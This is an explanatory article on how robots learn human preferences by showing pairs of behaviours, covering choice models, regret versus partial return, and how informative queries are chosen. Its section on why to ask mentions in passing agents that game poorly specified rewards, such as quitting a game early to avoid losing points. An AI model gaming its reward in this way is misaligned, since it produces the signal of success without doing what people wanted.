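# Asking about preferences by showing behaviour: how robots choose the examples, and the policies behind them

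## How can a robot ask about preferences by showing behaviour?

Preference-based reward learning lets a robot or software agent learn how a person wants a task done. The machine shows two or more examples of behaviour, the person picks the better one or ranks them, and the machine updates its estimate of what the person wants. For example, a robot arm might carry a mug of coffee across a table, past a seated person and an open laptop. It can swing wide of the person and pass over the laptop, or keep clear of the laptop and pass close to the person's shoulder. It plays both motions, on a screen or for real, and asks which is better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used a similar scene, with a person and a laptop beside the arm's path, to study how much a robot can learn from such questions.

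Two research groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently introduced the method in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a high score.) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's development from there to the training of large language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The examples are texts for language models and motions for robots.

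### Why ask in this way?

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the user wants. If someone could write down the right rule, the robot could search for the highest-scoring behaviour without asking any questions. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that success is hard to define formally in many tasks, and they ask what the rule would be for a household robot. Designers often reward signals that usually accompany success, and a learning agent can then produce those signals without succeeding. The survey's examples include agents that leave a game early to avoid losing points. In the mug example, a designer who rewards only speed will get an arm that cuts straight across the person's lap. A designer who adds a penalty for closeness must then decide how many seconds of delay a centimetre of clearance is worth. Few people could name that number, but most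 could watch two motions and choose the one they prefer.

The older alternative is for the user to show the robot what to do. The standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that would explain how a person performs the task. This needs good demonstrations, and Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives several reasons why they are scarce. A person must steer a robot arm's many joints together, and even when steering is easy, people's habits can differ from what they want the robot to do. He cites research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they did themselves.

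How hard it is to steer the robot depends on the controls. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach an arm to move a peg, take a measurement with a probe and wrap a cable. They taught it by pushing the arm through the motion by hand, with a joystick, and with hand gestures tracked by a sensor. Participants found hand guidance easiest, rating its mental demand at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. Wrapping the cable took them about 24 seconds with hand guidance and more than a minute with either of the other controls, but the robot succeeded in only 58% of its replays of the hand-guided wrapping. The joystick did best on the simple peg task, at 99%, so the difficulty depends partly on the task, and eight people is a small sample. Hand guidance also requires a person who can safely reach the arm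 and move it.

A demonstration can be ambiguous even when it goes smoothly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a user who demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup, concentrates on keeping it upright, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant to this user or whether the user had no attention to spare for it. In their model, how strongly each aspect of the task influences the demonstrator is the product of how much the person values it and how consistently the person attends to it. If either factor is near zero, so is the product, so low value and low attention lead to demonstrations that look the same. A robot that can ask can resolve the ambiguity by showing the user two routes that differ in little besides their distance from the laptop.

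Answering queries also takes less physical effort than giving demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from twelve people who answered queries with ratings from twelve others who gave demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

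The drawback is that each answer gives the robot little information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) observe in *APReL* that a choice between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down yields at most one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies were equally likely. A demonstration, by contrast, contains a decision at every time step.

### The robot's examples and the user's demonstrations

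Robotics papers use the word "demonstrate" both when a user shows behaviour to a robot and when a robot shows behaviour to a user, which can be confusing. A user demonstrates a task by performing it as well as possible while the robot records it to learn from. The robot shows an example as part of a question, and may be unable to tell whether the example is any good. Bıyık distinguishes the two by who is active. While the user demonstrates, the robot is passive and the user builds a motion from scratch. In a query, the robot selects the motions and the user only picks one.

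A user's demonstration is evidence of what the user values, because the user picked that motion out of everything the arm could do. In the model Bıyık uses, the probability that a user demonstrates a given motion grows exponentially with its reward. The robot's own example is not evidence of the user's preferences until the user responds to it. If the arm shows a route that grazes the user's ear, the user has not endorsed that route, and a program that treated it as a user demonstration would learn the wrong preferences.

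A robot can usefully show people bad behaviour. Merker and colleagues rendered the queries for their user study in simulation because an arm that executes arbitrary motions is dangerous without a safety filter, and a filter would have let through only acceptable behaviour. They cite other research in which reward functions fitted to data filtered this way gave too high a score to behaviour that people reject.

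In Bıyık's method, the robot first forms a rough estimate of the reward from a few user demonstrations, then refines it with queries. Bıyık also proves that this order is the most efficient when the robot has both sources.

### States, trajectories, rewards and policies

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the arm, the mug and the person. An action is what the robot does in one time step, for example sending a command to its motors. A Markov decision process is a model made of states, actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to finish.

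Features are numbers measured on a trajectory. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum distance to an obstacle as an example. Other researchers add up a measurement over all the states in the trajectory. Since the user compares whole trajectories, a feature can be any number that a program can compute from a whole trajectory, including one that treats early and late moments differently.

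A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Learning what the user wants then means learning the weights. Bıyık and colleagues use the linear form because it keeps the calculations tractable, and Dennler and colleagues defend it on the ground that the features can be as complicated as one likes. With the wrong features, however, it can fail badly. In a mini-golf task that Bıyık reports, users chose scores for eight targets. The shots that maximise a linear reward always land near the corners of the area the robot can reach, so the robot kept asking about the edges, whatever the user thought of the targets in between. Bıyık replaced the linear model with a more flexible, non-linear one for this task.

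A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory. If the policy or the world involves chance, running the policy again from the same state can produce a different trajectory.

A stationary policy chooses actions based only on the current state, while a time-dependent policy may choose differently in the same state at different time steps. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, define a time-dependent policy as a sequence of stationary policies, one for each time step, so every stationary policy is a special case. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, gives an example of each. A stationary policy can steer a car right when it is about to leave the road on the left, because that is sensible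 at any moment. An arm that must match the speed of a demonstrated movement throughout often needs a time-dependent policy. Or suppose the arm should stop beside the person for two seconds and then go on. If nothing in the state changes during the pause, a stationary policy with no randomness will never move the arm on.

Stationary policies are enough to reach the best possible score in a task that goes on forever, with later rewards discounted at a constant rate. But any trajectory a person can watch has an end, and Gan and colleagues note that stationary policies may not be enough when the task has a fixed end. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise reserves time-dependent policies for tasks with a limited number of steps.

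### From an answer to a belief

The robot needs a model of how the user's wishes lead to an answer. A person who prefers more room around the laptop will not always pick the trajectory with more room, because people misjudge distances, lose attention or find the two motions nearly equal. The usual model is the Bradley–Terry rule, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. When the robot shows trajectories A and B, the probability that the user picks A is

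P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the rewards are equal, the probability that the user chooses A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73; by 2, it is 0.88; and by 4, it is 0.98. Mistakes are common when the rewards are close and rare when they are far apart. The rule assumes that the user compares total rewards, which is only one account of what people judge.

The formula depends only on the difference in reward between A and B, so with a linear reward, any feature that has the same value for both cancels out. If both routes pass the laptop at the same distance, the robot can't learn from the user's answer how much the laptop matters.

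Many researchers multiply both rewards by a number called the rationality coefficient. When it is zero, the user chooses between the two trajectories at random, and the larger it gets, the more reliably the user picks the one with the higher reward. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the coefficient, so the robot cannot tell from the answers alone whether a person has strong preferences or answers carefully. Merker and colleagues therefore cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

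The rule extends to more than two options. The probability that the user picks a given trajectory is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of the rewards for all the trajectories shown. Dennler and colleagues model a full ranking as a series of these choices, in which the user repeatedly picks a favourite from the trajectories not yet ranked until none remain.

What the robot holds in memory is a belief, a probability distribution over possible reward functions. After each answer, Bayes' rule revises it:

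new belief in w = P(answer, if w is right) × old belief in w / total

where w stands for one set of weights and the total is the sum of the products in the numerator over all the candidates, so that the new beliefs add up to 1. The robot can apply the rule to one answer after another if each answer depends only on the current query and on the user's weights.

In a simple example, the first feature measures clearance from the person and the second measures clearance from the laptop, both in arbitrary units. The robot considers three weight vectors, all equally likely: (1, 0) for a user who cares only about clearance from the person, (0, 1) for one who cares only about clearance from the laptop, and (0.7, 0.7) for one who cares about both equally. The last vector uses 0.7 so that all three have about the same length. Trajectory A stays far from the person but passes over the laptop, so its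 features are (2, 0). Trajectory B passes very close to the person but leaves some room around the laptop, so its features are (0, 1).

| Weights | R(A) | R(B) | Chance of answer "A" | Belief after "A" | Belief after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Suppose the user answers "A". Each candidate starts at one third, so the products are 0.294, 0.090 and 0.223. Their sum, 0.606, is the probability the robot would have given this answer beforehand. Dividing by that sum gives new beliefs of 0.48, 0.15 and 0.37. A candidate's probability rises if the answer was more than 0.606 likely under it and falls if it was less, which is why (0.7, 0.7) goes up a little. The average weights move from (0.57, 0.57) to (0.74, 0.41). If the robot had to act now, it would give the person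 more room and the laptop less. It still can't rule out any candidate, because even a user who cares only about the laptop would pick A about one time in four.

If the robot asked the same question again and the person answered "A" again, the same calculation would move the belief to 0.60, 0.06 and 0.34. That change is probably too large, because the calculation assumes the two answers are independent evidence, and a person who sees the same pair twice is likely to repeat the first answer from memory.

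Real systems work with a continuum of weights. They store the belief either as a bell-shaped distribution with a few parameters or as a large sample of weight vectors that are plausible given the answers so far. In the user study by Merker and colleagues, the program drew a fresh sample after every response, so each new query depended on the participant's earlier answers.

### Which examples, and where they come from

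The robot in the worked example asked a good question, but it could have asked one that was easy for the user and taught it little. If it had started from equal beliefs and shown a trajectory with features (1, 1), roomy on both features, next to one with features (0, 0), the chance of the user picking the roomy trajectory would have been 0.73 under weights (1, 0), 0.73 under (0, 1) and 0.80 under (0.7, 0.7). After that expected answer, the robot's beliefs would have been 0.32, 0.32 and 0.35, almost unchanged.

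The robot has to choose which examples to show from a very large number of possibilities. For their simulations, Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories in each scene and set aside 60% of them for queries and simulated demonstrations. Those 30,000 trajectories make about 450 million pairs, but each participant in the user study answered ten queries per task. The common approach is to score candidate pairs by how much information the answer is expected to give the robot, then ask about the pair with the highest score.

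The other choice is the process that produces the examples. Merker and colleagues did not use a policy. They drew straight lines between random start and end points in the space of the arm's joint angles, and bent each one with smooth random deformations. Bıyık and colleagues built their software library to pick from a fixed set of trajectories, but researchers can add a planner that computes new ones. A robot can also run policies, stationary or time-dependent, and show the resulting behaviour. The process limits which questions the robot can ask. For example, if every trajectory in the set moves at a steady pace, the robot can't learn that the user would prefer it to stop and wait, however many questions it asks.

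## What does a person judge when comparing two behaviours?

The Bradley–Terry rule turns a difference in score between two trajectories into a probability that the user picks one of them, but it does not specify what the score measures. For a complete trajectory, total reward is a natural choice. But robots often show clips of only a few seconds, and a person watching a clip may care as much about what it is leading to as about what happens in it. If the robot assumes one kind of judgement and the person makes another, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible answer.

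### Reward within the clip, or distance from the best behaviour

The most common assumption is that people add up the reward inside each clip. Researchers call this sum the partial return:

partial return = reward at step 1 + reward at step 2 + … + reward at the last step

The partial return of each clip is then its score in the Bradley–Terry rule. The program can compute it from the reward for each step, without forecasting what happens after the clip. The robotics paper *PrefO2O* (2026) still uses this model, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) counts it as one of two mainstream models. The other is regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) because partial return does not account for the situations in which a clip starts and ends.

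Regret measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The definition uses the value of a state, written V\*, which is the most reward the robot can expect to collect from that state until the task ends. If actions have no random effects, then

regret = V\*(first state) − (partial return + V\*(last state))

V\*(first state) is the best total possible from the start of the clip, and the bracket is the best total still possible given what the robot did in the clip. A clip with no mistakes has zero regret. In the Bradley–Terry rule, a clip's score is now the negative of its regret, so the person is more likely to pick the clip with less regret.

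The two models can predict opposite answers. Suppose a delivery robot stands in a corridor, with its destination five cells to the right and a dead end three cells to the left. Each move loses the robot 1 point, and arriving earns it 10. The two cells furthest to the left each hold a coin worth 1 point, which disappears once collected. Clip A shows three moves to the right. Clip B shows three moves to the left, which collect both coins. From the starting cell, the best plan is to go straight to the destination, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5 points.

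| | Clip A: towards the destination | Clip B: into the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −1 |
| Value of the last state | 8 | 2 |
| Regret | 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0 | 5 − (−1 + 2) = 4 |
| Chance of being picked, by partial return | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Chance of being picked, by regret | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Someone who wants the parcel delivered will probably pick A. The two sums differ only in the coins, so a robot that assumes people judge by partial return can explain that choice only as a mistake or a dislike of coins. It will therefore lower its estimate of what a coin is worth, even though the person may value coins at exactly 1.

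When actions have random effects, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the robot's decisions, regardless of luck. At each step, they take V\* of the current state and subtract the total reward expected if the robot takes the chosen action and then behaves perfectly. The regret of the clip is the sum of these differences. Buying a lottery ticket therefore has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses, whereas its partial return is higher if the ticket wins.

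### Which model fits people's answers?

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a simple delivery game. Participants recruited online steered a van around a grid, learned what each event was worth in dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss (lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a participant gave, and partial return about 54%. Regret fits better, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. When the researchers held the difference in partial return between two clips fixed, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

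The regret model assumes that viewers can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best moves in the game hard to recognise, though bad moves were obvious. But they had also taught the participants the reward function, which nobody can do for a household robot that asks about preferences in order to learn that function.

Other papers propose models in between. *SP3O* (2026) includes the value of the clip's last state and action, on the grounds that a viewer can extrapolate a little beyond the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model that Marklund and Van Roy introduced in 2024, the "bootstrapped return", which is the reward in the clip plus the value of its last state. In the corridor, the bootstrapped return gives the same prediction as regret because both clips start in the same cell, whose value cancels out.

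Evidence from robotics is thinner. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Above each clip, the screen showed its total reward under the benchmark's own reward function, to help with close cases. The paper illustrates one type of comparison in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total, and explains that a high-scoring motion can look clumsy or indirect to a person. It gives no counts, so it is unclear how often this happened. The result also doesn't show whether the volunteers judged by partial return or by regret. They may have considered what would happen after the clip ended, or they may have added up rewards within the clip, as the standard model assumes, but included smoothness as a reward.

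### A target policy in mind

People may compare behaviours against an idea of how the task should be done, rather than in terms of reward. A driving instructor, for example, knows how a manoeuvre should look and can pick the attempt that comes closer. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) built a learning program on this idea in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. The program tries to find the target policy that the expert has in mind, and keeps a probability distribution over the possible policies. Each query shows the expert two short runs from the same starting state.

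Their model scores a run by its distance from what the target policy would have done:

d(A) = average distance between run A and runs of the target policy from the same state

P(A) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

The program measures the distance between two runs by adding up the gaps between their states and between their actions at each time step. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 much like the Bradley–Terry curve, and σ sets how often the expert errs. If σ is 1 and run A is closer to the target than run B by 1, the expert picks A 84% of the time. Because the program compares runs step by step, it counts a run that follows the target's route with a short delay as different from the target.

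In the corridor, an expert whose target policy goes straight to the destination would pick clip A, because it matches the target exactly, while an expert whose target policy collects the coins first would pick clip B. The program learns which policy the expert has in mind, but not the expert's reasons for preferring it.

Each policy in the study is a list of 12 to 100 numerical parameters, depending on the task. The program starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution that favours small parameter values and updates it with Bayes' rule. No simple formula gives the result, so the program draws a large sample of plausible policies with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a method that uses the slope of the probability to move towards more probable policies. To score a policy, the program must simulate it from the starting state of every query, so it needs a good simulator.

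Wilson and colleagues compared two strategies for choosing queries:

- Query by disagreement draws a starting state and two policies from the current belief, and simulates both. If their runs differ by more than a threshold, the program shows them to the expert; otherwise it tries another state. If no state passes within a set number of attempts, it uses the pair that differed most.
- Expected belief change generates a set of candidate queries in the same way, and estimates how far each possible answer would move the belief. It averages over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities, and asks the query with the largest expected change. This took about ten times as much computation.

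The baseline strategy drew both policies at random from the starting belief and ignored all earlier answers.

The researchers used four standard control problems: swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car), balancing a pole on a moving cart (Cart-Pole) and keeping a bicycle upright. Runs lasted 10 time steps in most tasks, although the paper gives both 10 and 20 for Cart-Pole. Bicycle runs lasted 300 steps, or only a few seconds of riding.

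The program learned the target policy in all four tasks, even from random queries. Choosing the queries made a large difference in Mountain Car and Cart-Pole. In Mountain Car, the program needed more than 500 random queries to match what it achieved with 50 chosen by expected belief change. In both tasks, many different parameter settings produce almost the same behaviour, so the two runs in a random query were often hard for the expert to tell apart. Choosing the queries made little difference in Acrobot, where 25 random queries were enough, or in the bicycle task. The bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, so the researchers started every run near balance, where even random queries separated good policies from bad ones. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle.

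The expert that answered these queries was a program, not a person. It had a hand-designed policy and chose its answers with the same formula the learner assumed. The results therefore show that the method works if people judge this way, but they are not evidence that people do.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

Researchers usually look for a preference model that better fits how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead changed how people answered, without changing the reward they had in mind. They used the same kind of delivery game and taught every participant its rewards. Some participants then received help or instructions meant to bring their answers closer to a target model, and a control group did not.

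The percentages below are the share of answers that agree with the target model when it always picks the clip it scores higher.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | Participants (changed / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the model | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
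| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people in one game, asked in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

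Showing the scores had a large effect, but a robot can do that only if it already knows the reward function, so the researchers treat this experiment as a proof of concept. Training people is more practical. Participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs. Both kinds of training worked within the same game, but only the partial-return training still worked when the questions came from a new game about a spaceship. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused, rating the difficulty at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 1.2 for the partial-return group. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired them out.

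The simplest change was to the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly moved answers towards partial return, by about ten percentage points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In the game with chance, some participants were asked which path they would prefer to start with. This wording was meant to favour the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the change in value from the first state to the last, and so includes good and bad luck. Neither new wording significantly raised agreement with its target model in that game.

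In all four experiments that tested both models, control participants, who received no help, agreed more with regret than with partial return. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, participants trained in partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3. However, the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the game or were not paying attention (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment), and buyers of a household robot will not have been screened this way.

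In most of the experiments, the changed answers also led to better reward functions when the program learned with the matching model. The clearest exception was the group trained in partial return, and the cause was the choice of clips.

### What the models imply for the clips

If people judge partial return, a clip must be long enough to include the consequences that matter. If both corridor clips continued until the robot reached its destination by the shortest route, clip A would earn 5 in total and clip B would earn 1, and partial return would predict the same answer as regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states the general rule that the two models coincide when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. In a long clip, however, one answer has to cover many actions, and *Repairing Reward Functions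 with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this makes it harder to work out which of them led to the preference.

Partial return also restricts the query policy, the policy whose runs the robot shows. If all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both sums equally, so the predictions stay the same. The robot then cannot distinguish a penalty of 1 per move from a bonus of 1 per move, even though the bonus would make it best to wander the corridor forever. To distinguish them, the query policy must produce some runs that end before the clip does, by success or by failure. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a run that ended early. When the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons in which one run reached the destination early, learning with partial return improved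 for every group.

Under regret, a clip can be much shorter, because the value of its last state accounts for everything that follows. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of all possible clips, answers based on regret reveal a reward function whose best policies are correct, whatever the clip length. The clips can also start in different situations. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a wall it has not yet hit, while another starts about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car, because only the second has lost any reward so far, but regret favours the second. The query policy must show situations whose prospects the viewer can judge, though it need not reach the goal. Regret is also harder to compute, because the program must estimate the best possible future under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues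 approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance.

A robot that assumes people judge partial return, when they actually judge regret, may still learn good behaviour. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* cites earlier proofs that the "reward" the robot learns approximates how much each action loses compared with the best one, and that maximising this reward still gives an optimal policy. But those losses depend on the layout. In the corridor, a move to the right loses nothing only because the destination is on the right, so the same numbers would mislead the robot if the destination moved.

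Under the target-policy model, both runs must start from the same state, because the person compares each with what the target policy would do from there. The runs must last long enough to look different, and the policy must be able to affect what happens from the starting state, as in the bicycle example. Policies drawn from the current belief are a natural source of examples, because each one is a guess at the target.

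The query policy may also affect the viewer's judgement. Regret assumes that the viewer imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace the perfect policy in the formula with whatever policy the viewer believes the robot will follow. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one who makes mistakes, so the viewer's preference depends on how well they think the car will drive. In their study, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

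Dandekar and colleagues suggest that viewers may base this belief partly on how the robot currently seems to behave. If so, a robot that shows clumsy runs early in training could lead people to favour cautious routes, and it would record that caution as a lasting preference. In the study's simulations, the best results typically came from answers based on what the agent could realistically achieve after training, so it is not always best for people to assume perfection.

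## How does the robot choose the most informative comparison?

People lose patience with questions, so a robot that learns from comparisons should make each one count. Active learning is the general name for methods in which a learner picks its own questions. With pairs of trajectories, one round has four steps:

1. The program draws a sample of weight vectors from its belief, so that likely weights turn up often and unlikely ones rarely. It usually does this with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time where the probability is higher.
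2. It gives each pair in a large set of candidates a score. To do so, it works out how likely the user would be to pick each trajectory under every weight vector in the sample.
3. The robot shows the user the pair with the highest score.
4. The program updates the belief with Bayes' rule and returns to step 1.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) ran this loop with 100 weight vectors and 500,000 candidate pairs. The robot plans only one question ahead in each round, because planning the best whole sequence is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of questions grows. Researchers disagree mostly about the score in step 2.

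### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, scored questions by volume removal. Think of the belief as a heap of sand spread over the possible weights, with a total volume of 1. When the user answers "A", the program multiplies the height of the heap at each weight vector w by P(A | w), the probability that a user with those weights picks A. Sand disappears wherever the answer was unlikely. A good question should remove a lot of sand whichever answer the user gives, so the score is the smaller of the two amounts:

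volume removal = min( average of [1 − P(A | w)], average of [1 − P(B | w)] )

The averages are taken over the sampled weights. Sadigh and colleagues searched for high-scoring pairs directly in the continuous space of car trajectories. In their driving simulations, this method approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not actively select questions or did not create new trajectories for them.

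The score is flawed because it gives its highest possible value to a question that teaches the robot nothing. In the mug example from the first section, the probability of the answer "A", averaged over the three candidate users, is 0.61. The answer "A" therefore removes 0.39 of the volume and "B" removes 0.61, so the pair scores 0.39, the smaller amount. If the robot instead shows the same trajectory twice, every candidate user picks either copy with probability 0.5, so each answer removes half the volume and the pair scores 0.5. No pair can score higher, because the two amounts always add up to 1 and the smaller can't exceed 0.5.

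Bıyık and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of identical options. They argue that volume removal worked in practice only because the best pair is hard to find. The search tends to stop at a pair that scores better than its neighbours, and that pair may be more informative than two identical trajectories.

A program can exclude exact duplicates, but near-duplicates cause the same problem. In the paper's example, a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate and believes that any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to suit the user. Volume removal leads it to ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody could see the difference between the two.

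### Information gain

The robot may be unable to predict an answer because it does not know what the user wants, or because the user has no clear preference between the two trajectories. Volume removal rewards both kinds of unpredictability. Information gain, the score Bıyık and colleagues proposed as a replacement, subtracts the second kind.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

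h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The information gain of a pair is then

information gain = h(average of P(A | w)) − average of h(P(A | w))

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the user's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible users in the robot's model. A pair scores well if the robot cannot predict which trajectory the user will pick but the user can choose confidently.

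For trajectories A and B, the first term is h(0.61) = 0.97. The second term is the average of the three candidate users' entropies (0.53, 0.84 and 0.92), which is 0.76. The gain is the difference, 0.21 bits. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. The table also includes the easy but useless question from the first section and a more extreme version of A and B.

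| Features of the two trajectories | Chance of picking the first, under (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 1): the pair A, B | 0.88, 0.27, 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0): roomy or cramped | 0.73, 0.73, 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4): extreme trade-off | 0.98, 0.02, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

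Volume removal gives the last two questions the same score. Information gain scores the extreme trade-off far higher than the other three questions, because a user who cares about only one kind of clearance will answer it almost without error. The question yields less than a full bit mainly because a user who values both kinds equally has to guess.

The formula equals an older one, the entropy of the belief before the question minus its expected entropy afterwards. *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models* (2022) traces the idea of choosing data this way to David MacKay's work in 1992, and the version based on answers to Houlsby and colleagues in 2011. The version based on answers is convenient here because the program needs only the probabilities it computed in step 2, so the calculation takes about as long as volume removal.

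The program estimates how easy a pair is for the user only from the difference in reward, using the Bradley–Terry rule. The score does not account for pairs that are hard because the motions are too fast to follow, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the human. The score also has no term for what the user learns, such as whether the robot is making progress.

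### The 2019 simulations and user study

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (an arm on a mobile base) reaching past an obstacle. In each task, they drew 100 random weight vectors to serve as simulated users, who made the kind of errors the learner assumed when answering. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weight vectors, which is 1 when both point the same way.

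With information gain, the learned weights approached the simulated user's weights faster in all four tasks. The simulated user also gave fewer wrong answers, meaning answers that contradicted its own reward function, and the difference was greatest in the early questions. Information gain reduced wrong answers only slightly compared with random questions.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a third answer, "About Equal", which simulated users gave more often when the two trajectories had similar rewards. With the paper's setting, a user who sees two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time. Identical trajectories then no longer get the highest volume-removal score. Volume removal improved, but the robot still learned faster with information gain.

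For the user study, the team recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, which encouraged them to answer consistently. In each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question they rated the ease of the choice on a seven-point scale and reported whether they could tell the two options apart.

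Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal gave them several pairs they could not distinguish, significantly more than information gain did in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end of those two tasks, participants compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights from one of the methods, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

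This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal with real people, though the groups were small and the participants had thought about the features beforehand. The study did not include randomly chosen questions, so it cannot show how much active selection itself helps people.

### When to stop asking

Every answer costs the user time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost from the information gain of each question, and the robot stops when no question is worth its cost:

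stop if the largest value of (information gain − cost) is below zero

Suppose the pair A, B is the only question available and the burden of asking it is counted as 0.18 bits. At first the expected information gain is 0.21 bits, so the robot asks. The expected gain from asking again would be 0.15 bits if the user picks A and 0.16 bits if the user picks B, so the robot stops after one question in either case.

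The cost can differ between questions. In one set of simulations, the researchers lowered the cost of pairs that differed much more in one feature than in any other, because such pairs may be easier to interpret. In another, every question cost the same. The researchers tuned the basic cost on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others, and the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The tuning used the simulated users' true weights to find where alignment levelled off. Real users' true weights are unknown, so a designer must instead decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

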